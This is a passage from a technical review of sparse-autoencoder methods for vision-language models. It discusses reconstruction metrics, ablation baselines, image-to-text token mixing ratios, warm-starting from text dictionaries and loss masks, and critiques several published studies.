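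Cosine similarity also needs a baseline. If the tokens in a group have equal norms and an average pairwise cosine similarity of $\rho$, their average similarity to the group's mean is $\sqrt{\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.6$ for image tokens and 0.2 for text tokens, an SAE that always output the modality's mean would score 0.77 on images and 0.45 on text. Subtracting the modality's mean from both the activation and the reconstruction before computing the similarity removes this advantage.

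High similarity is even weaker evidence of good reconstruction when a token has a massive activation. If one dimension contains 95% of the squared length, reconstructing only that dimension gives a similarity of 0.97. The error in the remaining dimensions should therefore be reported separately.

L0 should also be reported separately for image and text tokens. In the earlier BatchTopK example, the pooled L0 of 50 doesn't show that an image token has 55 active features and a text token has five or six. Outliers can behave differently from other tokens with large norms. In all 12 encoders that Ro and colleagues tested, BatchTopK activated fewer features on outliers than on the average patch, for example seven instead of 29 in DINOv2-B. This is probably because a few directions account for most of the outliers' norm. The result may not apply to ordinary image tokens in a language backbone, which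 can have large values in every dimension.

A fair count of dead features uses the same number of tokens from each modality and reports which features fired on images only, on text only, on both or on neither. The sample needs to be large to detect rare features, because a feature that fires on one text token in a million has a 37% chance of not firing on any of a million text tokens.

Good reconstruction scores in both modalities wouldn't show that images and text use the same features. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) compared separate SAEs for each modality with an SAE trained with an extra penalty, a group-sparse loss. In one comparison, the separate SAEs had the lower reconstruction error, 0.127 against 0.134. But they scored between 0.0 and 0.2 on three recall measures for finding the text that belonged to an image, while the SAE trained with the penalty scored between 5.1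 and 17.2.

### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Reconstruction error weights all directions equally, although the model may rely on some much more than others. Splicing measures how the error affects the model's output. Researchers run the model up to one layer, replace the activations at chosen positions with the SAE's output, run the remaining layers, and measure how much next-token loss or benchmark accuracy changes.

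To put the change on a common scale, many papers report loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss when the same positions hold an uninformative vector. A value of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 means it is no better than the uninformative vector.

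The share of loss recovered depends on which uninformative vector is used as the baseline. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with an average activation. Suppose the original loss is 1.0 and substituting the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 1.5. If zero ablation gives a loss of 11, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. If mean ablation gives a loss of 4, the same SAE recovers 83%.

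Zero ablation is usually a weak baseline. A vector of zeros is very different from what the later layers normally receive, and normalizing it still gives zeros. On text tokens, zero ablation also removes the massive activation that some models need as a constant. An SAE can then get much of its score from a single feature that restores this constant.

Mean ablation removes what is specific to the input and leaves the typical values in place. To find the attention heads behind spatial features, Naghashyar and colleagues replaced the image embeddings at the backbone's input with an average over many examples, which removed spatial detail while keeping the statistics plausible. An SAE evaluation on mixed tokens should use separate averages for image and text tokens, because a pooled average would replace each word with something close to an image vector. The first text token needs its own average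 so that its massive activation survives.

The baseline doesn't affect the ranking of two SAEs at the same layer of the same model, because $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the same for both. It matters in comparisons between layers, models or papers. Reporting the three losses themselves would let readers make either comparison.

Image and text positions need separate splicing runs as well as a joint one, because the separate effects may not add up to the joint effect. Varma and colleagues saw an extreme case in the version of DINOv2-small with four extra register tokens. Replacing one of these tokens with its mean changed the similarity of the model's representations by about 0.01, but replacing a second made it fall to about 0.50.

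Benchmark accuracy needs a baseline too, because a VLM can answer some questions without the image. Suppose a model scores 50% normally, 42% with mean-ablated image tokens and 47% with SAE reconstructions. The image contributes eight points, so the three-point drop with SAE reconstructions is a loss of more than a third of that contribution, even though it looks small next to 50%.

### Why late layers make this a weak test for images

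In a model like LLaVA, image tokens affect the answer only when later text tokens attend to them. No attention follows the last layer, so replacing the image-token activations there, even with random numbers, can't change the answer. A few layers earlier, the text tokens may already contain the image information needed for the answer, and then almost any reconstruction will leave it nearly unchanged.

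Rajaram and colleagues found signs of this in LLaVA-NeXT. They set all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time and had GPT-4o-mini rate the coherence of the resulting descriptions. Zeroing the tokens severely reduced coherence in early layers but had a negligible effect after layer 12. Three of their five SAEs are at layers 16, 20 and 24, where an SAE that output zeros for every image token would also leave the descriptions coherent.

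However, a fluent description of the wrong picture would still get a high coherence rating, so the test doesn't prove that the model has stopped reading its image tokens. Their steering experiments do support that conclusion, because adding a vector to the image tokens had less effect in deeper layers. Repeating the ablation with caption loss or question-answering accuracy as the measure would settle whether the model still reads them.

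Loss recovered becomes unstable in such layers because its denominator approaches zero. If ablating the image tokens raises the loss from 1.000 to 1.010 and splicing in the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 1.002, loss recovered is 80%. A measurement error of 0.002 in the spliced loss would move that figure by 20 percentage points. A large loss increase from splicing would still be a clear sign of a bad reconstruction, but a small increase is only weak evidence of a good one.

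In late layers, image tokens can still contain information that the model no longer uses. Rajaram and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the average image token and could recover an image's ImageNet class throughout the network. Training such a classifier on the original activations and running it on the reconstructions would test whether the SAE preserves that information. Classifying individual patches would be a stricter test, since errors that differ from patch to patch partly cancel in an average.

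### Reading the published figures

Liao and colleagues report an explained variance above 99% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20. This could simply reflect good reconstruction, because their SAEs allow up to 256 active features for activations with 3,584 dimensions. Their standard TopK baseline also exceeds 99%, so the score doesn't distinguish the two methods.

But the figure could also arise in other ways. All four layers come after the one that writes the text spike in this model. In a sequence of 300 tokens, a single spike token whose activation vector is 125 times as long as the others would allow a score above 99% even if the autoencoder missed half of the remaining variance. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened. Liao and colleagues connect the score to the quality of the image patches, but they don't say whether it includes text tokens or outliers. To make the score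 interpretable, they would have to report the formula, which mean it uses, and separate values for ordinary image and text tokens.

Their L0 is also not reported separately for each modality. The new method uses between 180 and 215 features per token instead of 256, but its extra penalties apply only to image patches, so a reader can't tell from the combined L0 whether text tokens also use fewer features.

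Naghashyar and colleagues report an FVU of 0.005, or 99.5% explained variance, averaged over layers for their text-only SAEs. This figure doesn't measure reconstruction of image tokens. It covers about 64 text tokens per example, many of which are probably prompt template, since the questions are short. Any template text before the image produces exactly the same activations every time, so an SAE can memorize them. A more informative figure would cover only the words of the questions, excluding the template, any padding and the first token.

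Rajaram and colleagues describe their loss recovered as "fairly competitive" with results for text-only models. They measured it against zero ablation on held-out captions, with reconstructions on image tokens, text tokens or both. Because zero ablation may raise the loss more in some models than in others, a fair comparison would need the losses with original, reconstructed and ablated activations at every layer, along with a mean-ablation baseline. Interpreting their benchmark results would also require the accuracy with image tokens ablated, especially for the three SAEs after layer 12.

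## In what proportion should image and text tokens be mixed?

If a developer runs a VLM on image–question pairs and keeps every token, the data and the model determine the ratio of image to text tokens. For the 50,000 VQAv2 pairs that Naghashyar and colleagues used, it was about nine to one. This ratio applies to short questions and 575 image tokens per picture.

Batra and colleagues trained on the same number of VQAv2 pairs with three different models. One of them, InternVL3.5, uses 256 image tokens for a single view. If the text stayed at 64 tokens per pair, the ratio of image to text tokens would be about four to one. With LLaVA-NeXT's maximum of 2,880 image tokens, it would be 45 to one. Longer text lowers the ratio. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) studies models that take in image patches without a separate vision encoder. Its pool of captions, documents, charts and instructions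 averages 254 image tokens and 86 text tokens per image, or about three to one.

The ratio also depends on which tokens the developer removes and whether repeated activations are stored once. If half of the 64 text tokens are prompt template, removing them raises the ratio of image to text tokens from 9:1 to 18:1. In a model that places the image first, five questions about one picture can share a single copy of its image-token activations, which would lower the ratio from 9:1 to below 2:1 without losing any information.

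### Token count and vector length together

At equal FVU, the ratio of image loss to text loss is the token ratio multiplied by the variance ratio. The table shows the image tokens' share of the loss for two mixes and two norm gaps, assuming that the variance of the activations is the same fraction of their mean squared norm in both modalities.

| | Image norms ten times text norms | Equal norms |
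|---|---|---|
| Nine image tokens per text token | 99.9% | 90% |
| One image token per text token | 99.0% | 50% |

Balancing the token counts therefore does almost nothing to balance the loss while the norm gap remains. To give each modality half of the loss by sampling alone, the developer would need 100 text tokens for every image token, and so would have to discard 899 of every 900 image tokens in the nine-to-one mix. It makes more sense to correct the norm gap first and then choose the ratio.

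These shares don't directly give the number of features that each modality gets. A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose images and text have no features in common, and each modality's FVU falls as a power of the number of features $F_m$ that represent it, so that $\mathrm{FVU}_m = c\,F_m^{-\alpha}$. Minimizing the total loss for a fixed dictionary size then gives

$$\frac{F_I}{F_T} = \left(\frac{p_I V_I}{p_T V_T}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

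where $p$ is a modality's share of the tokens and $V$ its variance. The next table uses $\alpha = 0.5$, an illustrative value, and a dictionary of 32,768 features. The last two columns compare each modality's FVU with its value in the bottom row.

| Image tokens per text token | Image norm ÷ text norm | Text features | Text FVU | Image FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 350 | 6.9 times | 0.71 times |
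| 1 | 10 | 1,450 | 3.4 times | 0.72 times |
| 9 | 1 | 6,150 | 1.6 times | 0.78 times |
| 1 | 1 | 16,384 | 1 | 1 |

Shifting an even mix toward images can hurt text far more than it helps images. Images can at most double their features, which lowers their error by no more than 29%. Text can lose nearly all of its features, which increases its error many times over. A different exponent would change the numbers but not this asymmetry, which is the best theoretical argument for a balanced mix.

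Two of the assumptions could be wrong. Some features may serve both modalities, which would reduce the competition between them, and image tokens may need more features than text tokens to reach the same FVU.

### Ways to change the mix

**Keeping fewer patches per image** is the most direct method. In the VQAv2 set, keeping a random 64 of the 575 image tokens would match the number of text tokens. The selection has to happen after the forward pass, since removing patches from the input would change the activations of all later tokens. The model still processes the whole image, so the method saves storage and SAE training time but no VLM computation.

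In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE almost entirely on text tokens. They used activations from layer 15 of MAIRA-2, a model similar to LLaVA that writes reports on chest X-rays. Each sample contained up to three images of 1,369 tokens each, and samples averaged 3,358 tokens. They removed the template text and kept only the last token of each image, because earlier tokens have access to only part of the image. That left 34.7 million training tokens from 158,555 samples, or about 219 per sample. At most three of those come from images, so there are at least 72 text tokens for every image token.

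They also divided all activations by a single constant, the mean norm of 22.34 over the filtered data, which preserves any relative difference in norm between image and text tokens. If MAIRA-2's image tokens had ten times the norm of its text tokens, images would still account for up to 58% of the loss. Images and text could therefore contribute about equally to the loss even though almost all the tokens are text. But a dictionary trained on one position per image has little chance to learn what individual patches contain.

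**Adding text-only data** raises the text share without discarding images, but unlike the words in a question about a photograph, the added words can't carry information from preceding image tokens. Adding encyclopedia articles to VQAv2 until the image and text token counts match would leave the SAE with the same 3.2 million examples of text that follows an image, now as a small minority. The developer therefore has to set three proportions, for image tokens, text after an image, and text alone.

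**Weighting the loss** keeps the data as it is and multiplies each token's error by a factor for its modality. If image tokens outnumber text tokens nine to one, a weight of nine on text gives both modalities the same total weight. With an L1 penalty, the weight has to apply to the penalty as well. If only the squared error is multiplied by $w$, the best activation for a feature of true size $a$ becomes $a - \lambda/(2w)$, so a weight of nine cuts the shrinkage of text features to a ninth. That may be welcome, but it also changes the sparsity of text. The auxiliary loss for dead features needs the same weights, or it will keep reviving features mainly for images.

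**Fixed quotas** put a set number of tokens from each modality in every batch. If the tokens are thoroughly shuffled, quotas hardly reduce the variation between batches, since a random batch of 4,096 tokens from a nine-to-one mix of image and text tokens already contains about 410 text tokens, give or take 19. Their main benefit is that the developer can draw from separate image and text pools in any ratio, although the smaller pool runs out first.

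### When sampling and weighting differ

Suppose a batch contains a share $q_m$ of tokens from modality $m$, with loss weight $w_m$ and average gradient $g_m$. The expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = q_I w_I\, g_I + q_T w_T\, g_T$$

The objective depends only on the products $q_m w_m$, so sampling the modalities equally gives the same objective, up to an overall scale, as keeping the natural mix and multiplying the text loss by nine. For a TopK autoencoder with plenty of data, the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. The two approaches differ in four situations.

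The first is noise, because nine-to-one batches contain few text tokens and a large weight amplifies whatever is unusual about them. If individual gradients are independent and have the same variance in both modalities, the weighted gradient has 2.8 times the variance of one from a balanced batch of the same size. A larger batch or a lower learning rate can compensate, but both require more computation.

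Matching 28.4 million image tokens by resampling 3.2 million text tokens means repeating the text about nine times. A text feature that fires on one token in 100,000 occurs 32 times in the text. Nine passes turn this into 288 training examples, but there are still only 32 different contexts, and the SAE may fit their accidental details. Weighting the text tokens more heavily makes the update from each example larger but doesn't add contexts either, so the only solution is to add new text.

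Repeated passes over the same data are fairly common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) trained SAEs only on image tokens from Gemma-4 E2B, a small Google model. It used 280 tokens from each of 50,000 images, or 14 million distinct activations, and made ten passes through them, for 140 million training examples. Whether ten passes are harmless depends on how rare the features of interest are, and can be checked by comparing the error on training images with the error on new ones.

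BatchTopK is the third case, because it selects active features by the size of their activations and does not use loss weights. In the earlier nine-to-one example, each image token got about 55 features and each text token five or six, and weighting the text loss would not change the selection rule. In a balanced batch, the same rule gives each image token 91 features and each text token nine. Both numbers rise because fewer image tokens share the same total, but the ratio stays at ten because it comes from the difference in length between image and text activations.

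The fixed threshold that replaces the batch rule at inference depends on the training mix. If the developer trains on balanced batches and then runs the SAE on ordinary nine-to-one data, the average number of active features rises from 50 to about 83. L0 values measured on different mixes therefore can't be compared.

Finally, whether a feature is classed as dead depends on how many tokens it fires on, so giving text tokens more weight in the loss wouldn't rescue a rare text feature. Lou and colleagues list a dead-feature threshold of 0.0001, presumably a minimum firing rate. A feature that fires only on text, on one text token in 2,000, would fire on one token in 20,000 in a mix with nine image tokens per text token, which is below that threshold. In a balanced mix it would fire on one token in 4,000, which is above it.

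### Storage, shuffling and near-copies

Image tokens take up most of the disk space used to store activations. At two bytes per number, a 4,096-dimensional activation takes about 8 kilobytes, so one picture in LLaVA-MORE takes 4.7 megabytes per layer, while the accompanying question takes about half a megabyte. All of VQAv2 takes 259 gigabytes per layer, which would fall to about 52 gigabytes with 64 image tokens per picture. A LLaVA-NeXT picture at the maximum of 2,880 tokens takes almost 24 megabytes per layer.

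Larger runs produce too many activations to store. *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2025), a study of why VLMs do poorly at search, trained an SAE for Qwen2-VL-7B on approximately 28 billion activations, which would fill about 200 terabytes at two bytes per number. Instead of storing them all, it kept a buffer of activations in random order and drew training batches from it, to stop the SAE from learning correlations between neighbouring positions.

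How well a buffer mixes the data depends on how many documents it holds. Lou and colleagues report that they could cache fewer batches for LLaVA-NeXT than for Chameleon because LLaVA-NeXT's image input used so much GPU memory. They list 32 buffer batches of four prompts each for LLaVA-NeXT, and 64 batches of 16 prompts each for Chameleon. If the buffer size is the product of these numbers, as it is in common SAE software, the LLaVA-NeXT buffer held 128 documents and the Chameleon buffer held 1,024. A training batch of 4,096 tokens would then contain about 32 tokens from each LLaVA-NeXT document, so one unusual image could noticeably affect a batch.

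Zhang and colleagues don't describe a buffer. They inserted the SAE into a layer of LLaVA-NeXT-8B and trained it with a batch size of eight and four accumulation steps. If the batch size counts whole samples on one device, each update used 32 samples. Those could contain up to 92,000 image tokens, but from only about 32 pictures.

Tokens from the same picture resemble each other, so they count for less than independent ones. Survey statistics has a standard formula for this. If two tokens from the same image have correlation $\rho$, then $m$ tokens from that image are worth

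$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens for estimating an average, such as a gradient. With $\rho = 0.1$, which is an assumption here, 576 tokens are worth 9.8 and 32 tokens are worth 7.8. Keeping 32 tokens per image would preserve 80% of the information with one-eighteenth of the storage. The freed space could then go to other images, provided that the developer can afford to run the VLM on them.

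Subsampling patches can miss small objects. If an object covers four of an image's 576 patches, a random sample of 32 will miss it about 80% of the time. But with 18 times as many images and the same total number of tokens, the SAE trains on patches of such objects as often as before, and in more varied settings. A developer with a fixed set of images can't do this, and loses rare visual features by subsampling.

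Adding images doesn't add variety among tokens that look alike in every image. The dead tokens and attention sinks that Fan and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5 would still make up about 40% of the image tokens after random subsampling. If LLaVA-MORE has the same proportion, removing all of them would lower the VQAv2 ratio of image to text tokens from 9:1 to about 5:1. Keeping a few would still let the dictionary represent them.

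Repetition biases text SAEs in the same way. According to *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), every training prompt begins with the same start marker followed by some token, so the data heavily overrepresents activations that depend on only one or two tokens. The SAE in effect memorizes the most common of these and uses a few features for each. A fixed chat template in front of every image is a more severe case, and counting its identical activations as text would do very little to balance the mix.

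### The argument for balance in LLaVA-NeXT

Rajaram and colleagues argue most explicitly for controlling the mix in a language backbone. They wanted one dictionary for both text and image features in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. They cite an earlier finding that the features a text SAE learns depend heavily on its training data, and conclude that a multimodal SAE needs good paired data and a balance between text and image tokens.

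The five SAEs, at layers 8 to 24, were trained on ShareGPT4V, a set of 1.2 million captioned images. Training used 1.5 billion tokens in batches of 4,096, or about 366,000 updates. The L1 penalty rose from zero over the first 5% of training, and the learning rate fell to zero over the last 20%.

However, they give no ratio and didn't compare different ratios. "Balance" might mean equal numbers of image and text tokens, or only that they shuffled the two together. Equal numbers would have required 750 million text tokens, or 625 for each of the 1.2 million images. If the captions and prompts were shorter than that, the team would have had to reuse text. An L0 of five for all tokens combined doesn't show the balance either, because an even mix could produce it with an average of nine features on image tokens and one on text tokens.

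The dictionary's image features seem to work. The vectors that steer the model from one ImageNet class to another can be rebuilt from the SAE's decoder directions, and twenty features are enough to reproduce most of the steering effect.

The splicing results on three question-answering benchmarks, MMMU, MMMU-Pro and A-OKVQA, raise more doubt about text. Accuracy fell only slightly with reconstructed image tokens but almost to chance with reconstructions at all positions. A dictionary that represented text poorly would produce this pattern. But if the problem were simply too little text in the mix, the loss on held-out captions should have suffered too, and the team considered it competitive with text-only work. This favours the team's explanation that captions differ from multiple-choice questions, though the caption result is not decisive because it relies on a zero-ablation baseline.

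The best ratio may change with depth. When the team zeroed the image tokens after layer 12, the coherence of the model's descriptions hardly changed. If the text tokens already carry the image information by layer 16, an SAE meant to explain the model's answers there has more to learn from text tokens, while an SAE at layer 8 still needs good coverage of images.

Expert raters judged what 25 SAE features per layer represent. For each feature, they looked at text and image examples at different activation levels and described the text and images separately. A feature counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The proportion of multimodal features rose with depth. With only 25 features per layer, a proportion near one half has a standard error of ten percentage points, so the overall trend is more reliable than any difference between neighbouring layers.

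The raters applied the same procedure to 50 of the model's own neurons per layer. The multimodal share rose with depth among the neurons too, which suggests that the trend comes from the model rather than from SAE training. But far more neurons than SAE features responded only to text. Since the SAE's training mix can't affect the neurons, this difference could mean that text had too little weight in the SAE's loss. It could also come from the very low L0, which leaves room only for the most common features. Training the same SAE with more text would distinguish between the two explanations.

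### No controlled comparison

No published experiment appears to vary the ratio of image to text tokens used to train a backbone SAE while keeping everything else fixed. Most works don't report the ratio they used.

| Work | Training data | Tokens | Image tokens per text token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaram and colleagues | 1.2 million captioned images | 1.5 billion | "Balanced", no figure |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT's fine-tuning data, about 779,000 samples | Not given | Not given |
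| Lou and colleagues | 100,000 documents with images and text | About 123 million | Not given |
| Naghashyar and colleagues | 50,000 VQAv2 pairs | 31.6 million | 8.9 |
| Bouzid and colleagues | 158,555 chest X-ray samples | 34.7 million | At most 1/72 |

The token count for Lou and colleagues is their 30,000 training steps times the batch size. The last ratio comes from the limit of three images per sample. The ratio varies by a factor of more than 600 across the works for which it can be calculated.

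Liao and colleagues describe image patches and text tokens as equivalent units in their reconstruction loss for Qwen2.5-VL. Without reweighting, each modality's share of such a loss depends on its token count and activation norms.

The closest thing to an ablation is a comparison by Lou and colleagues of two SAEs, one trained on 100,000 samples from the Pile, a text collection, and the other on 100,000 samples from Obelics, a collection of web documents with their images in place. The Obelics SAE's reconstruction loss was 38.3% of the Pile SAE's on multimodal models and 50.6% on their text-only counterparts. Taken at face value, these results mean that adding images helped even on text.

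That reading is doubtful. On LLaVA-NeXT, the Obelics SAE had about twice as many active features per token, which could by itself explain a lower error. The two collections also differ in their text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images. It also covers only two mixtures, one with no images and one with an unreported share of them, so it can't show which proportion between them would work best.

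Bouzid and colleagues' results don't fill the gap either. Of their 16,384 features, 1.8% had descriptions that predicted well when the feature would fire, and 46% had descriptions that did worse than chance. The language model that wrote the descriptions received only text, so the test can't show how well the dictionary represents images.

VLM developers do run such sweeps for their own training data. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang et al., 2026) compared several mixes of text-only and image–text sequences. A ratio of 70 to 30 gave the best visual understanding, with slightly lower scores on text benchmarks. An SAE is far smaller than the models trained in that study, so cost probably doesn't explain the lack of an equivalent SAE experiment.

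### Which mix to aim for

Without an ablation, the choice depends on what the dictionary is for. Equal shares are a reasonable default when nobody knows which features will matter, and the lopsided tradeoff in the simple model above supports them. They are easy to achieve with whole-image embeddings. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) trained on equal numbers of image and caption embeddings from CLIP, since each image-caption pair supplies one of each. In a backbone, equal shares require discarding image tokens or finding more text. Matching token counts is also only a convention, because one word piece is not inherently equivalent to one image patch.

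A second option is to copy the mix the VLM was trained on. Zhang and colleagues did this for LLaVA-NeXT, down to the exact formatting of text and images. The dictionary then fits the data that shaped the model, and its feature frequencies reflect that data. But LLaVA models are trained in several stages, starting with a backbone trained only on text. Zhang and colleagues used data from only the last stage, fine-tuning, and the mix across all stages would be overwhelmingly text.

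Even a single stage can have a very different mix from VQAv2, with more text tokens than image tokens. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* splits its tokens evenly between text-only and image–text data, and image tokens make up 37% of the total. Brown and colleagues use 256 tokens per image, which puts the image share at about 22% if all sequences are equally long and captions average 100 tokens.

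This target also has a problem in principle. Both studies compute the training loss on text tokens only and use image tokens purely as context, and their developers chose a mix that makes the model good at predicting text. An SAE has to reconstruct the image tokens themselves, so there is no particular reason to expect the same mix to suit it.

The third target is the data on which researchers will use the SAE. The collapse that Rajaram and colleagues saw on multiple-choice questions supports this target, if their explanation is right. An SAE for studying visual question answering should then be trained on questions, instructions and answer options as well as captions. But the resulting dictionary may not transfer to other uses, just as MAIRA-2's X-ray dictionary presumably wouldn't.

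Training data can match the intended use without matching its token counts, though. Visual question answering has nine image tokens for every text token because of how the model divides up images, and this ratio is unrelated to how much each token contributes to the answer. A reasonable starting point is to take images and prompts from the intended use, scale the two modalities separately, and sample equal numbers of image and text tokens, with most of the text coming after an image. A higher share of image tokens is easy to justify for an SAE that will mainly be used to locate objects in images.

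This is a judgement, but testing it would take fairly little compute. One could train TopK autoencoders on a single layer with image shares of 10%, 50% and 90%, keeping the total number of tokens and the scaling the same, and measure FVU separately on a common set of held-out image and text tokens. If the simple model is roughly right, text error should rise steeply as the image share approaches 90%, while image error barely improves. If both errors were nearly flat across the three mixes, the ratio would matter much less than the norm gap, and developers could keep whichever mix is easiest to collect.

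## Should training start from a text dictionary, and which tokens should count in the loss?

A developer can warm-start an SAE by continuing to train a published text dictionary on the VLM's activations, instead of starting from random weights. The developer also has to choose a loss mask, which limits the training loss to certain token positions. A mask that counts only text tokens or only image tokens sets the mixing ratio to one of its extremes.

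Two papers from the same Oxford group test both choices. Naghashyar and colleagues worked on LLaVA-MORE, and Batra and colleagues extended the method to PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. Most of their decisions follow from their goal of finding which features of a language model change when it learns to use images.

### How masks and warm starts work

Let $m_i$ be 1 if token $i$ counts in the loss and 0 if it doesn't. The masked reconstruction loss is

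$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_i m_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2}{\sum_i m_i}$$

A TopK autoencoder handles each token separately, so masking a token in the loss has the same effect as deleting it from the training data. But with BatchTopK, a masked token still competes for active features unless the code also excludes it from the selection. With JumpReLU, the mask must also cover the sparsity penalty, or image tokens will keep raising the thresholds in a run meant to fit only text. Batra and colleagues used JumpReLU for PaliGemma 2 and say the mask applies to the reconstruction loss, but don't say whether it also covers the penalty.

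The mask also determines which features can change. For a feature $f$ with decoder direction $d_f$ and activation $z_{f,i}$ on token $i$,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_f} \;\propto\; -\sum_i m_i\, z_{f,i}\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)$$

If a feature never fires on a token counted in the loss, its gradient from that loss is zero. The feature then keeps the direction it had in the text dictionary unless an auxiliary loss moves it.

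The Oxford group started its SAEs for LLaVA-MORE from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a suite of 256 TopK autoencoders for the text-only Llama-3.1-8B-Base. Each autoencoder has about 32,000 or 128,000 features, and the group used the smaller size. The SAEs for PaliGemma 2 started from Gemma Scope, and those for InternVL3.5-2B started from Qwen-Scope, a similar suite from Alibaba's Qwen team. The group trained one SAE at the output of every layer on activations from 50,000 VQAv2 pairs. Three variants started from the text dictionary and differed in whether the loss counted all tokens, only image tokens or only text tokens. A fourth started from random weights and counted all tokens.

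### The LLaVA-MORE results

For each mask, the table gives the mean FVU over LLaVA-MORE's 32 layers, the range across layers, and how far the decoder directions moved from the text dictionary.

| Start | Tokens in the loss | Training tokens | Mean FVU | FVU range | Decoder directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | All | 31.6 million | 0.032 | 0.013–0.123 | Rotate strongly in early layers, less in later ones |
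| Llama Scope | Image | 28.4 million | 0.037 | 0.017–0.123 | Rotate strongly in early layers, less in later ones |
| Llama Scope | Text | 3.2 million | 0.005 | 0.000–0.037 | Stay close throughout |
| Random | All | 31.6 million | 0.050 | 0.020–0.198 | Unrelated to the text dictionary |

The text-only SAEs have by far the lowest error, although they were trained on only a tenth of the tokens. Batra and colleagues attribute this to text-token activations in the VLM still being close to those the text dictionary was trained on. The image-only and full-sequence SAEs have to adapt to the difference between the projector's outputs and the language model's own activations.

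That explanation is plausible, but the FVU values don't test it. Neither paper says which tokens went into each variant's score, but each variant was much more likely scored on the tokens in its own mask than on full sequences. Full-sequence scoring would mean that the text-only SAEs reconstructed mostly image tokens, which they never trained on, seven times better than the SAEs that did train on them. The reported full-sequence score of 0.032 also fits scoring by mask, since it is close to 0.034, the nine-to-one average of 0.037 and 0.005, although this calculation assumes that both modalities have similar variance.

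If so, the low text error means only that text tokens are easier to reconstruct with this dictionary, not that a text-only mask produces a better SAE for the VLM as a whole. To compare the masks, the group would have to score every variant separately on ordinary image tokens and ordinary text tokens.

Outliers could also have lowered the text FVU, since neither paper reports whether the first token was excluded. If one text token in 64 had 100 times the norm of the others, an SAE that reconstructed that token perfectly and output a constant for the rest would have an FVU of about 0.006. In at least one layer the reported text FVU rounds to 0.000, so 50 active features explained more than 99.9% of the variance. A dominant first token is a more plausible explanation for this than near-perfect reconstruction of people's questions.

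### Is the random start a fair control?

The full-sequence and random-start SAEs were trained on the same tokens with the same mask, so their scores are comparable. The warm start helped at this budget, lowering the mean FVU from 0.050 with random initialization to 0.032.

The training run was very short, however. Rajaram and colleagues used 47 times as many tokens (1.5 billion) to train their SAEs from scratch. Batra and colleagues give a batch size of 32 for LLaVA-MORE. If that means 32 image–question pairs, as the padding of the batches suggests, one pass through the data takes about 1,560 updates. The learning rate rises over the first 1,000 of these, so it would have been at its full value only for the last third of training. This schedule is too short for a randomly initialized SAE, but a warm-started one can do well under it because He and colleagues had already done most of the training.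 The FVU of a randomly initialized SAE after a long run remains unknown.

Batra and colleagues also compared the two dictionaries by their effect on the model. They ranked features by how much more often they fire on spatial questions than on general ones, then removed each top feature's direction $v$ from the text tokens at every layer:

$$y \leftarrow y - (y^{\top} v)\,v$$

On VSR, a set of yes-or-no statements about where objects are, removing one of ten features from the warm-started dictionary lowered accuracy by 10.1 points on average. Doing the same with the random-start dictionary raised accuracy by 0.2 points. The paper concludes that ordinary SAE training on a VLM doesn't recover the features that matter.

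That conclusion is too strong, because the two sets of features were also selected by different rules. The warm-started features had to pass an extra filter for how far their directions had moved from the text dictionary, which can't be applied to features trained from a random start. Without that filter, the ten selected features all came from a single early layer and fired on every VSR example, so the ranking couldn't distinguish a spatial feature from one that is always on.

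The ranking also works badly on a warm-started dictionary. In PaliGemma 2, removing the features it chose without the filter lowered VSR accuracy by 15.1 points, but lowered general VQA accuracy by 25.9. A fairer comparison would give the random-start SAE a realistic amount of training, discard features that fire on nearly everything, and then apply the same ranking to both dictionaries.

### What decoder drift measures

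The Oxford group measures how far a feature has moved by comparing its decoder direction before and after training:

$$c_f = \cos\!\left(d_f^{\text{text model}},\, d_f^{\text{VLM}}\right)$$

A value near 1 means that the direction has hardly changed. This interpretation holds only if feature 500 in the new dictionary continues feature 500 in the old one, which requires a warm start.

The text-only SAEs stayed close to Llama Scope in every layer, partly because of the mask. Nearly half of LLaVA-MORE's features never activated on VQA text after training. These features probably received little or no gradient, so they would stay aligned however multimodal training had changed the model. A dictionary trained on a wider range of text might have shown more drift.

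The group calls a feature adapted if its $c_f$ is in the lowest 25% and its visual energy, defined as its mean squared activation on VQA inputs, exceeds a small cutoff. The share of adapted features differs considerably between models.

| Model | All features | Adapted | Share of the most rotated quarter that passes the energy cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | About 1 million | 5% | One-fifth |
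| PaliGemma 2 | About 420,000 | 20% | Four-fifths |
| InternVL3.5-2B | About 920,000 | 13% | About half |

These figures don't measure how much of each dictionary changed in multimodal training. The first condition always selects a quarter of the features, even if none has moved much, so the share cannot exceed 25%. The differences between models come entirely from the energy cutoff, which was about 0.001 for LLaVA-MORE and 0.01 for PaliGemma 2. The two models' activations also may not be on the same scale.

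A separate check on PaliGemma 2 gives a much lower estimate. Batra and colleagues searched the whole text dictionary for the best match to each new feature. They classed 96.4% of features as preserved, 3.4% as rotated in place and 0.2% as newly emerged. No feature had moved to another index, which supports comparing features by index. The rotated and new features number about 15,000, but the adapted set contains about 85,000, so at least four-fifths of the adapted features count as preserved in this check.

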